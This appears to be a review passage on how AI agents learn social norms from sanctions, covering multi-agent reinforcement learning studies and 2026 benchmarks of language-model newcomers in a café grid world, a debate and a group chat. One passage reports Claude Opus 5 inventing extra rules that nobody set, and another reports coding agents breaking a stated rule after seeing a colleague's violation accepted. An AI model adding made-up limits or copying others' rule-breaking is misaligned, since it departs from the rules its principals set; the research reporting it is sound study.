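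After 5,000 steps, the average beliefs of 20 agents were 0.87 for the tests and 0.80 for the teaching sessions, higher than for any control norm. This was an easier task than the commons, since each run mixed the two protocols with only six control norms, drawn from a pool of 30. The simulated clinic also rewarded agents for following the two real protocols and penalised them for violating them, so an agent could learn from its own results which norms were real. Even so, after one agent completely violated the teaching rule, its belief in two control norms rose suddenly along with its belief in that rule. Li, Petruchik and colleagues would prefer agents to infer the right protocols without these rewards and penalties, but leave that to future work.

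## Agents that learn what to punish from a public record of sanctions

The agents in the simulated commons forgot their duties partly because none of them could object when a cleaner turned back. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) gives simulated agents a way to object and a shared record of every objection. Each agent uses the record to learn what the group disapproves of, and earns a reward for punishing the same things. The agents start with no norms and no list of possible norms, so they can only learn rules they have made together.

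An agent shows disapproval by firing a beam at a neighbour, which Vinitsky and colleagues call zapping. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps. If a second one hits within 50 steps, the target loses 10 points and is removed from the game for another 25. Whenever one agent has another in range, the record counts a zap as disapproval and anything else as approval. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to driving, where every moment that a driver within earshot doesn't honk at you counts as approval. All agents receive the full record, which lists who could have punished whom, what the potential punisher saw, and whether it fired.

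### From a few zaps to a rule

1. At first agents act more or less at random. They zap each other by accident, or to keep a rival away from food.
2. The record stores every zap and every opportunity that an agent let pass.
3. Each agent trains its own classifier on the record. This is a neural network that takes the image a potential punisher saw just before it decided, and estimates the probability of a zap.
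4. An agent earns a bonus for zapping when its classifier's estimate is at least one half, and pays a penalty for zapping when the estimate is lower. Holding fire earns and costs nothing.
5. Zaps cost their targets time and points, so agents learn to avoid whatever attracts them.
6. The new zaps enter the record, and the classifiers train on those too.

Zaps are rare, so training gives the punished and unpunished cases equal total weight. As a result, a well-trained classifier's estimate exceeds the threshold of one half for any behaviour that attracts more zaps than average. Suppose agents zap grey neighbours on 3% of opportunities and coloured ones on 2%, perhaps because grey agents often stand among the berries. If both are in range equally often, the classifier's estimate is about 0.55 for grey and 0.44 for coloured. Agents then receive a bonus for zapping grey neighbours and a penalty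 for zapping coloured ones, so a difference of one percentage point can grow into a rule. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. The classifiers are private, but they train on the same record, which pushes the group towards the same rule.

### Berries and pollution

Vinitsky and colleagues tested these agents in two games where a group does well only if enough members work towards the same goal. In the berry game, 16 agents share 384 patches that can grow red, green or blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more patches it has, so the group gets the most food by planting a single colour, but planting takes time that an agent could spend eating. Half the agents get two points for a red berry and one for any other, and the other half have the same preference for green. In the second game, apples grow well only if agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two types of pollution.

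Agents take on the colour of whatever they last planted or cleaned, and can turn grey when they eat without working. A grey agent is therefore usually a free-rider, and its neighbours can tell this from its colour without having watched what it did.

The baseline was the same reinforcement learner without the classifier or the bonus. Over 20 runs of the berry game, groups with the classifier planted more than half the patches with one colour on average, and collected more reward than baseline groups even after subtracting the reward they lost by being punished. Over ten runs of the pollution game, they concentrated on one type of pollution and again collected more reward. They zapped about as often as baseline groups in the berry game and more often in the pollution game, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom they zapped. In the berry game, grey agents and planters of the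 second most common colour were more likely to be zapped than planters of the dominant colour.

Agents in the pollution game that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves still beat the baseline but did worse than agents with the public record. Shrinking the bonus and penalty to 0.9 points, slightly less than the value of an apple, also reduced the benefit a little.

### Useful, useless and harmful rules

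An agent earns the bonus for agreeing with the group about what to punish, regardless of how the punishment affects anyone's welfare. We can roughly estimate what is at stake in the berry game from the published growth rates if we assume that agents eat every berry as soon as it grows and don't choose by colour.

| What the patches grow | New berries per 100 steps | Points per 100 steps, whole group |
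|---|---|---|
| An even mix | 12 | 16 |
| All blue | 37 | 37 |
| All red or all green | 37 | 55 |

No agent prefers blue, yet many runs ended with mostly blue berries. If agents happen to plant blue early and punish free-riders, the classifiers learn to label blue planters as approved, and anyone who switches to red risks being zapped. By these figures, a blue rule is worth more than twice as much as no coordination, but a third less than a red rule. Under a red rule, the agents who like green get half of what a green rule would give them.

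Early accidents seem to determine which colour dominates, but the cues that agents can see determine which rules are possible. In an earlier version of the berry game, agents who had finished planting turned grey when they ate, and their neighbours took them for free-riders. These agents learned to recolour berries rapidly just to keep their own colour and avoid punishment. Vinitsky and colleagues removed this unnecessary work by making agents less likely to turn grey once one colour dominates. The agents therefore learned useful rules partly because the designers chose a visible cue that tracks useful work. With a worse cue, the same learning process could have led them to enforce something pointless.

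Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms. They also stopped training the classifiers partway through, after 100 million steps in the berry game and 50 million in the pollution game. When they let training continue in the pollution game, collective reward rose sharply and then fell. They offer two possible explanations. Once nearly everyone works, the remaining stray zaps hit workers, so the classifiers may learn that the group disapproves of work. Alternatively, once nobody free-rides, the record contains no more examples of punished free-riding, and the classifiers may forget that it was an offence. Vinitsky and colleagues didn't establish which explanation is right.

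### A second taboo, on a harmless berry

Many human rules have no obvious use. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018), which introduced the term "silly rules", gives an example from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and mending arrows, which they keep warm in smoke and fit only with dark feathers. On nine trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A learner that looked for the purpose of each step would probably leave out the smoke and the dark feathers. But one man makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him for it. His violation and their mockery are the best evidence that the Awá have rules about how to make arrows.

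*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a pointless rule can help a group learn a useful one. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, collect berries of 24 colours worth four points each. One colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, each further berry is worth only one point to it. By then it has usually eaten so many other berries that it can't tell which colour caused the drop.

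The experiment had three conditions: no taboo, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and a taboo on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. When an agent ate a taboo berry, the program marked that agent with a colour that only the others could see. The program left enforcement to the other agents, who could profit by punishing a marked agent.

| Who gets punished | Punisher | Target | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
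| A marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| An unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

Agents learned to avoid the poison with either set of taboos, but never without a taboo. After the early stages, groups with taboos also earned more than groups without any, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. Groups with the extra, pointless taboo spent less time poisoned than groups with only the useful one. They also earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth tenths of training, although the result for the sixth was no longer significant after correcting for testing ten periods. Later in training, they ate fewer taboo berries in total, despite having twice as many kinds to avoid.

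Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit of a second taboo to practice. Punishing takes skill, because an agent has to recognise a marked neighbour, chase it and aim. A second taboo produces more offenders to practise on, and the skill carries over from one rule to another, although agents have to learn to obey each rule separately. Once punishment is quick and reliable, an agent that eats the poisonous berry loses points soon afterwards and can connect the loss to the berry.

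Tests of single agents support part of this account. Köster and colleagues put agents one at a time in a room with a single object. Those trained with the extra taboo were quicker to punish a marked agent and more inclined to avoid the poisonous berry. Populations that punished more in the first fifth of training also spent less time poisoned in the second fifth. The correlation was strong with one taboo (−0.79) but weak with two (−0.39), where it could be chance. A population that learns everything quickly would show the same pattern, so the correlations don't prove that practice was the cause. The comparison between conditions is better evidence that the extra taboo helped, but it doesn't show why.

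The design also makes it very easy for the skill to carry over from one taboo to the other. Both taboos produce the same mark, so a punisher never needs to know which berry its target ate. Practice at spotting littering would help less with spotting a failure to tip, because the two look nothing alike. Under this explanation, a second useful rule should provide the same practice as a pointless one, but none of the three conditions included two useful rules.

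### What a pointless rule costs

Every justified punishment lowers the group's reward by 20 points, as much as the group loses when a poisoned agent eats about seven berries. Punishing an agent for eating a harmless berry brings the group no direct benefit. The extra taboo on that berry can make up for this loss only by helping agents learn about the poison faster. It did so for a time, but late in training it no longer raised collective reward.

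One benefit of the extra taboo may last longer. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reported in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier version of the study, that some populations with only the useful taboo relapsed into punishing unmarked agents, while populations with both taboos did not. These relapses matter because each mistaken punishment loses 55 points. They also found that the extra taboo tended to help more in larger groups and when the poison was harder to identify, though not consistently. The advantage was greatest with eight players, the number used in the main experiment, so the main result may overstate the benefit.

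Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a different reason for having pointless rules, and a clearer limit on how many a group can sustain. In their model, agents know the rules but not how many members are willing to punish, and they leave if they think too few are. Each interaction under a pointless rule lets them see whether one more member would punish, without any risk of harm. Groups with many pointless rules that placed little burden on members therefore survived unfounded doubts about enforcement better, and broke up faster when enforcement had collapsed.

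Agents that are willing to punish signal this in every interaction, which deducts a small fee from their points. If 95% of interactions concern pointless rules, a punisher signals 20 times for each interaction that matters. At a fee of 0.02 points, the total is 0.4, while the most an agent can expect to gain from an important interaction is 0.5. In the simulations, groups with many pointless rules collapsed rapidly at this fee, while groups with few kept their members. At a fee of 0.0005, the total would be only 0.01.

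### No rule behind the record

Cranefield and colleagues' learner allows for punishments of agents that broke no norm, because in their model the norm exists before anybody enforces it and a punisher can be wrong about it. Köster and colleagues' taboos also exist before anybody enforces them, and punishers can be wrong about them too. The program marks an agent that eats a taboo berry even if nobody ever punishes that agent.

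In the world Vinitsky and colleagues built, an act is a transgression only if the group has punished similar acts before. The record counts a zap fired to steal a berry as disapproval, and if enough agents zap the same sort of target, the group does come to disapprove of it. Falsified records could therefore change the norm as well as mislead agents about it. Because there is no hidden rule to learn, a classifier's accuracy, which passed 90% in trial runs, measures how well an agent predicts its neighbours.

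An individual violation can go unpunished. If agents usually zap grey neighbours, a grey agent that no one zaps has still broken the rule. But if the whole group permanently stopped zapping grey agents, the rule would no longer exist.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) adds a causal condition, taken from Westra and colleagues. A community socially maintains a pattern when its members' reactions to conformity and non-conformity explain why individuals follow it. A habit that everyone happens to share doesn't qualify. The ban on facing east that emerged in the commons probably doesn't either, since agents there never reacted to anyone who broke it. The berry colours are more likely to qualify, because an agent that switched colour was more likely to be zapped.

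### Why the punishing continues

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* explains the stability of norms by treating punishment as a convention, a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent. Each sanction encourages compliance and also sets a precedent for punishing the same behaviour again. Someone who starts punishing a different behaviour adds one weak precedent against many old ones, so changing a norm generally takes many people acting together. People seem to learn how to punish from each other. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* studies this learning, which involves informal rules about how to enforce other rules.

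In the two simulations, Vinitsky's agents respond to a bonus and Köster's to a payment of 35 points. Köster and colleagues concede that they didn't explain where this generous reward would come from. *A Theory of Appropriateness* objects that results like these can depend heavily on numbers the modeller picks, and instead treats a sanction mainly as information for bystanders. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, your friend learns what you expect of prime ministers, even though the prime minister loses nothing. *In Search of Machine Normativity*, by contrast, holds that punishment can change an agent's behaviour only if the agent has something at stake.

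The pollution game fits poorly with the theory's conjecture that populations tend to keep their established norms, because the useful behaviour did not last when the classifiers went on learning. If forgetting was the cause, compliance weakened the norm by removing the violations that had refreshed the classifiers' memory of the precedents. The theory's agents have long-term memories, which should protect them from this, and stopping the classifier's training is a crude substitute for such a memory. But an agent with a frozen classifier would keep earning its bonus for enforcing the old rule even after its neighbours had adopted a new one.

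## Language-model newcomers and hidden rules

The agents that learned from a public record of sanctions had no hidden rule to find. Three tests from 2026 put a language model into a group that already has a hidden rule, which the model must work out. Language models know far more about human manners than any of the earlier learners, but this knowledge is little help in two of the tests, which use arbitrary rules. Such rules are common in human groups and may help them practise enforcement.

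### A café, a debate and a group chat

NormGym, which Li and colleagues published in November 2026, is a grid world where the newcomer learns its way around a café. Six to ten agents share the room, each in an orange, green or blue shirt. At every step the newcomer moves one square or waits. It has an errand, such as ordering at the counter, then leaving by a particular door.

One of 50 hidden rules applies. Twelve of them restrict where agents may go (everyone must leave by the left door, for example). Eleven govern how or when agents move (for example, only on even-numbered turns). Sixteen fix the shape of the queue, which may have to zigzag or form a staircase, and eleven divide seats, doors or space among agents, often by shirt colour. A violation puts a red cross, visible to everyone, on the offender for one step. The newcomer also loses 20 points for a violation, as many as it earns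 for completing an errand.

After each of 200 steps, the model writes down its best guess at the rule. It then keeps its final guess for six new errands, three in the café and three in another building such as a bank or a library. Li and colleagues set up each errand so that the shortest route breaks the rule. The model succeeds only if it finishes the errand without breaking the rule.

In *Reading the Room* (Wynn et al., October 2026), a newcomer debates difficult multiple-choice questions with two established members. The newcomer is Gemma-3 4B, a small model, and the members are both GPT-5 Nano. The members follow one of 48 rules about wording or layout, such as including a star emoji in every reply or writing the invented word "drendal" instead of "and". If the newcomer's reply follows the rule, the members share their reasoning, which helps it answer correctly. Otherwise they send only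 "No response." Over 50 questions, the newcomer starts by watching and gradually takes part more.

*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) puts a model into a group chat with three or four characters played by another language model. The group might be discussing exam results or a software bug, and it has a hidden rule about tone or form, such as answering bad news with a dark joke or keeping factual answers to a single line. The 14 rules form seven opposing pairs, so a model that always writes long, sympathetic messages will fit into some groups and break the rules of others. When the model breaks a rule, the characters respond in one of six ways: disapproving emoji, silence, an indirect remark, a direct callout, a change of subject or a mocking imitation. Each chat lasts at most eight turns.

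| | Café | Debate | Group chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of disapproval | A red cross on the offender | "No response." | Emoji, silence, remarks or mockery |
| What the sign identifies | The offender and the move | The reply, but not what was wrong with it | Sometimes the offence, sometimes nothing clear |
| Does the newcomer know there may be a rule? | Yes | Only with some of the methods tested | No |
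| Can it succeed by copying the others? | Rarely, because they have different errands | Yes | Often |

### How often the newcomer succeeds in the café

Li and colleagues tested seven language models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of errands the newcomer completed without a violation. The last column gives the percentage of goals it reached in the café, whether or not it broke the rule.

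| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success elsewhere | Goals reached in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 | 90.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.3 | 4.0 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.3 | 0.6 | 38.3 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0 | 0 | 11.7 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7 | 88.7 | 99.7 |
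| Best human on each of 25 rules | 88.0 | 88.0 | 100 |

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the rule raised its success in the café by 47 percentage points, so most of its failures came from not knowing the rule rather than from inability to follow it. It also reached more of its goals, which suggests that uncertainty about the rule had interfered with the errand itself. Scores fell only slightly in new buildings, so the stronger models had learned mostly about the rule rather than about one room.

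For the human figure, Li and colleagues report the best result on each rule, not the average. Fifty people each tried two rules, so about four people tried each rule. If every person had an even chance of success, at least one person in four would succeed about 94% of the time. The figure therefore shows that people can solve these tasks, which is what Li and colleagues meant it to show, but not that a typical person beats Claude Opus 5.

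The two strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also had different weaknesses. Both succeeded in 69% of errands under rules about places. Under rules about queues, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 67% and GPT-5.6 Sol in only 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did better under rules for sharing seats and space, with 48% to Claude's 30%, though the difference was only six errands.

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained ordinary reinforcement learners from scratch, one for each rule, for a million steps each. The simpler of the two designs reached every goal in the café when violations and collisions carried no penalty. With penalties, it learned that standing still was safe and spent more than half its steps waiting. It reached about a tenth of its goals and succeeded in only 8% of errands.

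### Own violations and other agents' violations

Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to score every written guess against the true rule on a scale from 1 to 7. Human raters agreed with about 70% of the scores they checked. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off short of the right answer, even though the models kept breaking the rule and getting crosses. Guesses improved most after a model's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents obeyed the rule.

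Even a perfect learner would show some of this difference. A newcomer that acts on its guess gets a cross only when the guess allowed something forbidden, so each of its own crosses proves the guess wrong, whereas a cross given to someone else may be what the guess predicted.

The test also presents sanctions against the model more prominently than sanctions against other agents. When the newcomer gets a cross, the text includes a note about it. The model's memory then records it, along with up to five older ones that have dropped out of the ten-step history. A cross on another agent appears only in the image, for one step. The memory lists where the other agents stood but not which of them had crosses, so a model may lose that information if it doesn't write it down. Listing every agent's crosses in the text would show how much of the difference comes from the display.

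Li and colleagues trace in detail one run that is harder to explain this way. At step 40, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another group. Between then and step 96, the other agents made 173 such moves, about three per step, and none received a cross. The model changed this belief only at step 96, when one of its own moves drew a penalty.

The Bayesian learner's odds calculation shows how much evidence the model had ignored. If the group marks a share *q* of violations, each unmarked violation multiplies the odds of the supposed rule by 1 − *q*. The café marks every violation, so a single unmarked violation disproves the rule. This isn't guaranteed in the instructions, so a cautious newcomer might allow for missed violations. If the group marked only half of them, ten unmarked violations would cut the odds to about a thousandth of their starting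 value, and the model saw that many within a few steps. If the rule were real and the group marked only one violation in twenty, the chance of 173 unmarked violations in a row would be about 1 in 7,000.

A newcomer's own penalties also do little to correct its belief in a rule that doesn't exist. A penalty can reveal a prohibition the newcomer didn't know about, but to learn that a supposedly forbidden action is allowed, it needs to see an agent take that action without being punished. If the newcomer obeys the imaginary rule, that evidence can come only from other agents. Models that learn little from others' unpunished moves are therefore likely to end up with too many rules.

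In its final guesses, Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more rules when only one was in force. Of all the rules it stated, 43% were additions that the true rule neither contained nor implied, and another 29% repeated general instructions, such as avoiding collisions. In one case it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a required route to the exit and several areas to keep out of. Claude still had the highest success rate, because following a nonexistent rule lowers success only when it prevents the newcomer from completing its errand.

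People seem to use other agents' behaviour more than the models do. Most human participants in the café said they had relied on watching others, or equally on that and their own violations. These self-reports are weaker evidence than the measured changes in the models' guesses.

### Learning from examples in a chat

Jacniacki and Bilski found that two of their six models responded to other members' obedience. For each chat, they counted how often the other members had followed the rule before the model first broke it, then measured the share of the model's later actions that broke it again. If a model learns from examples, more examples should go with fewer repeat violations. The rank correlation between the number of examples and the share of repeat violations was −0.33 for Claude Opus 4.7 and −0.24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where −1 would mean that more examples always went with fewer repeats.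 It was indistinguishable from zero for Gemma 3-27B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3-70B and Mistral Medium 3.1.

A correlation like this could arise without any learning. A model whose usual style happens to suit the rule will tend to break it late, after many examples, and seldom break it again. But the other four models share many of the same stylistic habits and show no correlation, which counts against this explanation.

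All six models followed some rules much more often than their opposites. On average, they complied 99% of the time when a group expected informal address and 64% when it expected titles and formality. They also complied more often with groups that wanted full replies than with groups that wanted brief ones. The opposing pairs matter because a high score on one rule may show only that the rule matches how the model already writes.

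Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in both tests. It used examples in the chats but succeeded in only 24% of errands in the café. This may be because copying works better in a chat. When everyone else writes short messages, a model that does the same is following the rule, even if it never infers that one exists. In the café, the other agents are heading elsewhere, so a newcomer that copied their moves would end up at the wrong table. It has to infer the rule from their behaviour and apply it to its own errand.

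Jacniacki and Bilski also planned a more direct test of learning from others' violations. In about half of the scenarios, a character was supposed to break the rule and be sanctioned before the model first acted, but they don't compare these scenarios with the rest. Their audit found characters breaking the rule in only 2.1% of chats, so either the audit left out the planned violations or most of them never happened.

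Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #4* (2026) reports an experiment in which 94% of coding agents broke a stated rule after seeing a colleague's violation accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only legitimate work. The coding agents could copy the violation directly, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol in the café had to notice that its own rule didn't fit what it saw.

### Getting an answer out of the debaters

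In the debate, a newcomer that simply remembered its last ten discussions rarely followed the rule, even when Wynn and colleagues used Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. Accuracy on the questions stayed below 30% because the members kept withholding their reasoning.

Wynn and colleagues then added what they call a normative module, which rewrites each of the newcomer's draft replies before the members see it. They tried four designs for the module, which can run on a different, stronger model.

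| Module | What it examines | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Past debates between members | Rewrites the draft to match them, without stating a rule |
| Infer + Edit | Past debates between members | States the rule in a sentence or two, then applies it |
| Contrastive | Members' replies and the newcomer's rejected replies | Looks for the difference, states the rule, then applies it |
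| Theory of Mind | Members' and newcomer's replies, with notes on what each agent seems to believe | Revises its stated rule using the notes, then applies it |

Direct Edit, the simplest copying method, was the most reliable. It followed the rule in 61% of rounds on average, more than the methods designed to understand the group, although it doesn't use sanctions or involve stating the rule. Infer + Edit reached 63% with Gemma 4 31B, but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. If a weak model misstates the rule, the mistake carries over into every reply it edits afterwards.

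Tracking beliefs helped a weak model somewhat. Across six rules, Qwen3 8B followed the rule in 20% of rounds with the Theory of Mind module, compared with 2% with Infer + Edit. Adding a layer that modelled what members think about each other's beliefs raised this by only one percentage point and required 40% more model calls.

Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory alone is not enough and that a newcomer needs an explicit component for learning norms. However, their comparison is not quite fair, because the instructions differ. The newcomer's instructions tell it to find constructive ways to restart the conversation if others won't engage, but they don't mention a rule. The instructions for Infer + Edit, Contrastive and Theory of Mind say that the members follow a hidden convention, and those for Direct Edit say to match the members' style. Some of the improvement may come from these hints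 rather than from the design of the modules.

The scores also combine two abilities, learning a rule and carrying it out. The modules followed rules that called for a single insertion, such as a symbol or fixed phrase, 61% of the time. When a word had to appear an exact number of times, they succeeded only 17% of the time, compared with 42% when it had to appear at least a certain number of times. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B began its replies with the invented word "gramblix" in 62% of the rounds that required it, but with "zorbax" in fewer than 2% of the rounds that required that word. The two rules are equally easy to understand, so the difference must have another cause, perhaps how the model processes the two words.

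### Habits copied along with the rule

Wynn and colleagues next gave individual members habits that the group didn't enforce. In one debate, the rule was to include a lightning symbol, while the members' habits included adding a star and using the words "side" and "velmish". The Theory of Mind module inferred that every reply must contain all four. In another debate, the rule was to include a star, but the only rule the Contrastive module inferred was to include "velmish", which was a habit.

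The better a module followed the rule, the more habits it tended to copy. The two modules that compare accepted and rejected replies copied somewhat fewer habits than Infer + Edit, so using sanctions seems to have helped a little. More accurate descriptions of the rule did not reliably reduce the copying, because a module could describe the rule correctly and still list the habits alongside it.

In many cases the newcomer copied habits more often than it followed the rule, but this comparison exaggerates the problem. Wynn and colleagues counted a reply as copying if it contained any of the habits. If a module independently included the feature required by the rule and each of three habits half the time, it would follow the rule in 50% of replies and copy at least one habit in 88%. Some copying may also be accidental, since "side" is an ordinary word. Direct Edit's copying is hardly a failure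 of judgement, because its instructions tell it to imitate the members. The invented rules that the other modules wrote down are better evidence of such a failure.

The group's sanctions don't correct this mistake. Members answer any reply that contains the lightning symbol, whatever else it contains, so they treat a newcomer that copies everything the same as one that knows the rule. The imaginary prohibitions in the café persist for a similar reason, since obeying them never results in a cross.

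A newcomer could find the real rule by leaving features out of its replies. If the rule requires only one of four candidate features, the newcomer could omit two from one reply. If the members still answered, the required feature would be one of the two it had kept, and otherwise one of the two it had dropped. Omitting one of the remaining two from the next reply would then identify the rule. This takes two replies, and the newcomer takes part in dozens, but it must risk breaking the rule on purpose. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should ask whether the group would have rejected a reply that lacked a particular feature.

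They also tested habits that took up many words. Replies could be no longer than 200 words, and members now had habits such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. Both the newcomer and its module were given the limit. A newcomer that identified these habits as optional could have dropped them and kept the rule, but accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply with nearly every combination of module and model. Gemma 4 31B, previously the strongest model, lost more than half of its performance on both measures.

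Wynn and colleagues take this to show that the models kept copying even when it put them at a disadvantage, since the models that had copied most before were the worst affected. They contrast this with studies of young children, who also copy pointless actions but do so less when it puts them at a disadvantage.

GPT-5.6 Sol was better at ignoring habits in the café. Li and colleagues took eight rules that it had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit, such as using the same exit or pausing after every move. It still succeeded every time under six of the rules. It succeeded less often under the other two, which closed a door, and in one of these it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and giving way. This test is easier than the debate because it includes only rules that the model had already mastered. Copying the pauses would also have done little except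 slow the newcomer down, so its success doesn't show that it never copied them.

### Crosses, silence and mockery

A red cross is informative because it appears immediately and applies to one agent's latest move, one of only five possible actions. The newcomer still has to work out whether the problem was the place, the timing or the position of the other agents. The message "No response." is just as reliable, but it applies to a whole reply, where the fault could be a missing symbol, a forbidden word or the number of paragraphs.

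Silence in a group chat is more ambiguous, because people ignore acceptable messages too. Jacniacki and Bilski measured how often a model made a "repair" within three turns of a sanction. A repair could be an apology, a retraction, a change of style or some other sign of backing down.

| Model | Sanctions followed by a repair |
|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% |
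| Gemma 3-27B | 71.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% |

Direct callouts led to repairs most often (80.4%) and mocking imitation least often (61.4%). The other four kinds of sanction, including silence, fell in between. Jacniacki and Bilski suggest that models often fail to recognise irony as disapproval. The language model that judged the chats found the kind of sanction that the scenario called for in only 72% of chats with a violation. In the rest, the characters may have delivered a different kind, or the judge may have misclassified it. If the characters did sometimes deliver a different kind, the difference between callouts and mockery may be larger than measured.

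A repair is weaker evidence of learning than an errand without violations, because an apology alone counts as a repair here. A model could apologise after every offence and still fail every errand. *In Search of Machine Normativity* warns that a language model may apologise and promise to change without changing its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7's 84.3% therefore can't be compared with Claude Opus 5's 55.3% in the café.

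One published chat shows how uncertain the labels can be. Claude Opus 4.7 plays an engineer in a group that expects one-line answers to simple factual questions. When a colleague asks whether some tests are passing, it gives a fifteen-word explanation of why the tests wouldn't catch the bug, and the judge marks this as a violation. Another colleague then says she will run a different set of tests, and the judge counts that as the group ignoring the engineer. The engineer's next message describes the cause of the bug in about twenty words, and the judge counts it as a repair, although it is longer than the message marked as a violation. A human reader might see the whole exchange as an ordinary work conversation.

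In one clearer case, Llama 3.3-70B played a friend helping to plan a trip in a group with the same rule, and it kept sending long messages about cabins and board games. The judge recorded two violations, four sanctions and no repairs.

The tests also differ in what the newcomer has to lose. *In Search of Machine Normativity* criticises experiments in which models are told what is at stake, because these can't reveal what models would care about on their own. The café test has this limitation, since its instructions state the 20-point penalty. The chats have no scores, and the model is asked only to respond as it naturally would. If it changes its style after a row of disapproving emoji, it is acting on a tendency it already had, most likely from its training on human conversation.

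### Training and newer models

Li and colleagues tried to teach a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to learn rules in the café. They trained it on 33 rules and tested it on the other 17, which came from the same four families. The exercises were picking the hidden rule from a list, choosing a permitted move, and judging whether somebody else's move broke the rule. They also trained a version on moves and judgements together.

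| Training | Score on the exercise, before and after | Success on new rules in the café |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| Picking the rule | 17% to 47% | 3.9% |
| Choosing a move | 26% to 56% | 2.0% |
| Judging others' moves | 53% to 80% | 0% |
| Moves and judgements | 40% to 70% | 13.7% |

The model improved a great deal at each exercise, but little of this carried over to the full task. The best result was seven successful errands out of 51 (13.7%). After training on judgements alone, the model was about 80% accurate at telling whether another agent's move broke the rule, compared with 50% for guessing, but it completed no errand without a violation. Unlike the other versions, though, this one was at a disadvantage because it hadn't first studied examples of successful errands.

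Training also didn't fix the model's main weakness, which was that its guesses barely changed after it saw other agents obey or break the rule. The design of the exercises may partly explain this. Each one gives the model a ready-made history and rewards a single answer about a single moment, and none directly rewards revising a guess as new evidence comes in. A larger model might gain more from the same training, since this one is far smaller than the models that did well in the café.

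None of the three tests includes the newest models. *More Rules, Longer Lists?* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the closest result. It tested agents that rewrite their own stored notes after feedback. The agents had to discover hidden groupings, and each level added a new rule to the earlier ones. They saw one example, then learned of one more item that belonged and one that didn't, and had to classify new items.

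The agents barely learned with the model that Qiu and colleagues used to check that the tasks were fair. With the stronger GPT-6-Sol, two of the note-keeping methods learned from feedback alone. One of them, Dynamic Cheatsheet, helped inspire the Infer + Edit module, which also worked well only with a strong model. Stating a rule and then applying it may therefore become more dependable as models improve. But each agent in this test worked alone and received feedback on its own task, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-6-Sol would learn any more from watching other agents than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

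## Telling real violations from mistaken and false accusations

A learner that relies on violations has to know when one has happened. Some of the simulations described so far supply this information, such as the café, where a red cross appears on every offender. Elsewhere, someone has to judge whether an agent broke the rule. That judgement can be wrong even when the rule is written down, and an agent that reports a violation may be mistaken or lying.

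### Checking behaviour against a written rule

*Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which three language models read 80 stories about a family of four and decided whether anyone had broken each of ten household rules. Each story was a computer-generated list of 6 to 30 events, such as Emily moving a tomato to a white crate. ChatGPT-4 agreed with the majority view of three people in 86% of cases, Mixtral in 81% and Llama 2 in 58%.

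These scores overstate how well the models detect violations, because most cases contained none. ChatGPT-4 missed about half of the violations that people found, and wrongly reported one in about 4% of the other cases. These figures and its overall accuracy imply that about one case in five contained a violation. A program that never reported a violation would have scored about 79%, nearly as much as Mixtral and far more than Llama 2. Some of ChatGPT-4's misses may have been cases where it answered "cannot be determined", which He and colleagues counted as "no violation".

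ChatGPT-4 was right about prohibitions around 90% of the time and about obligations around 82% of the time. Two obligations account for the difference: keeping most fruit and vegetables in the refrigerator (62.5%) and having whoever is closest to a ringing phone answer it (70%). It averaged 92.5% on the other three. The phone rule requires an observer to keep track of where everyone is, and the models had no floor plan. The difficulty may therefore depend more on what an observer has to know than on whether the rule is an obligation.

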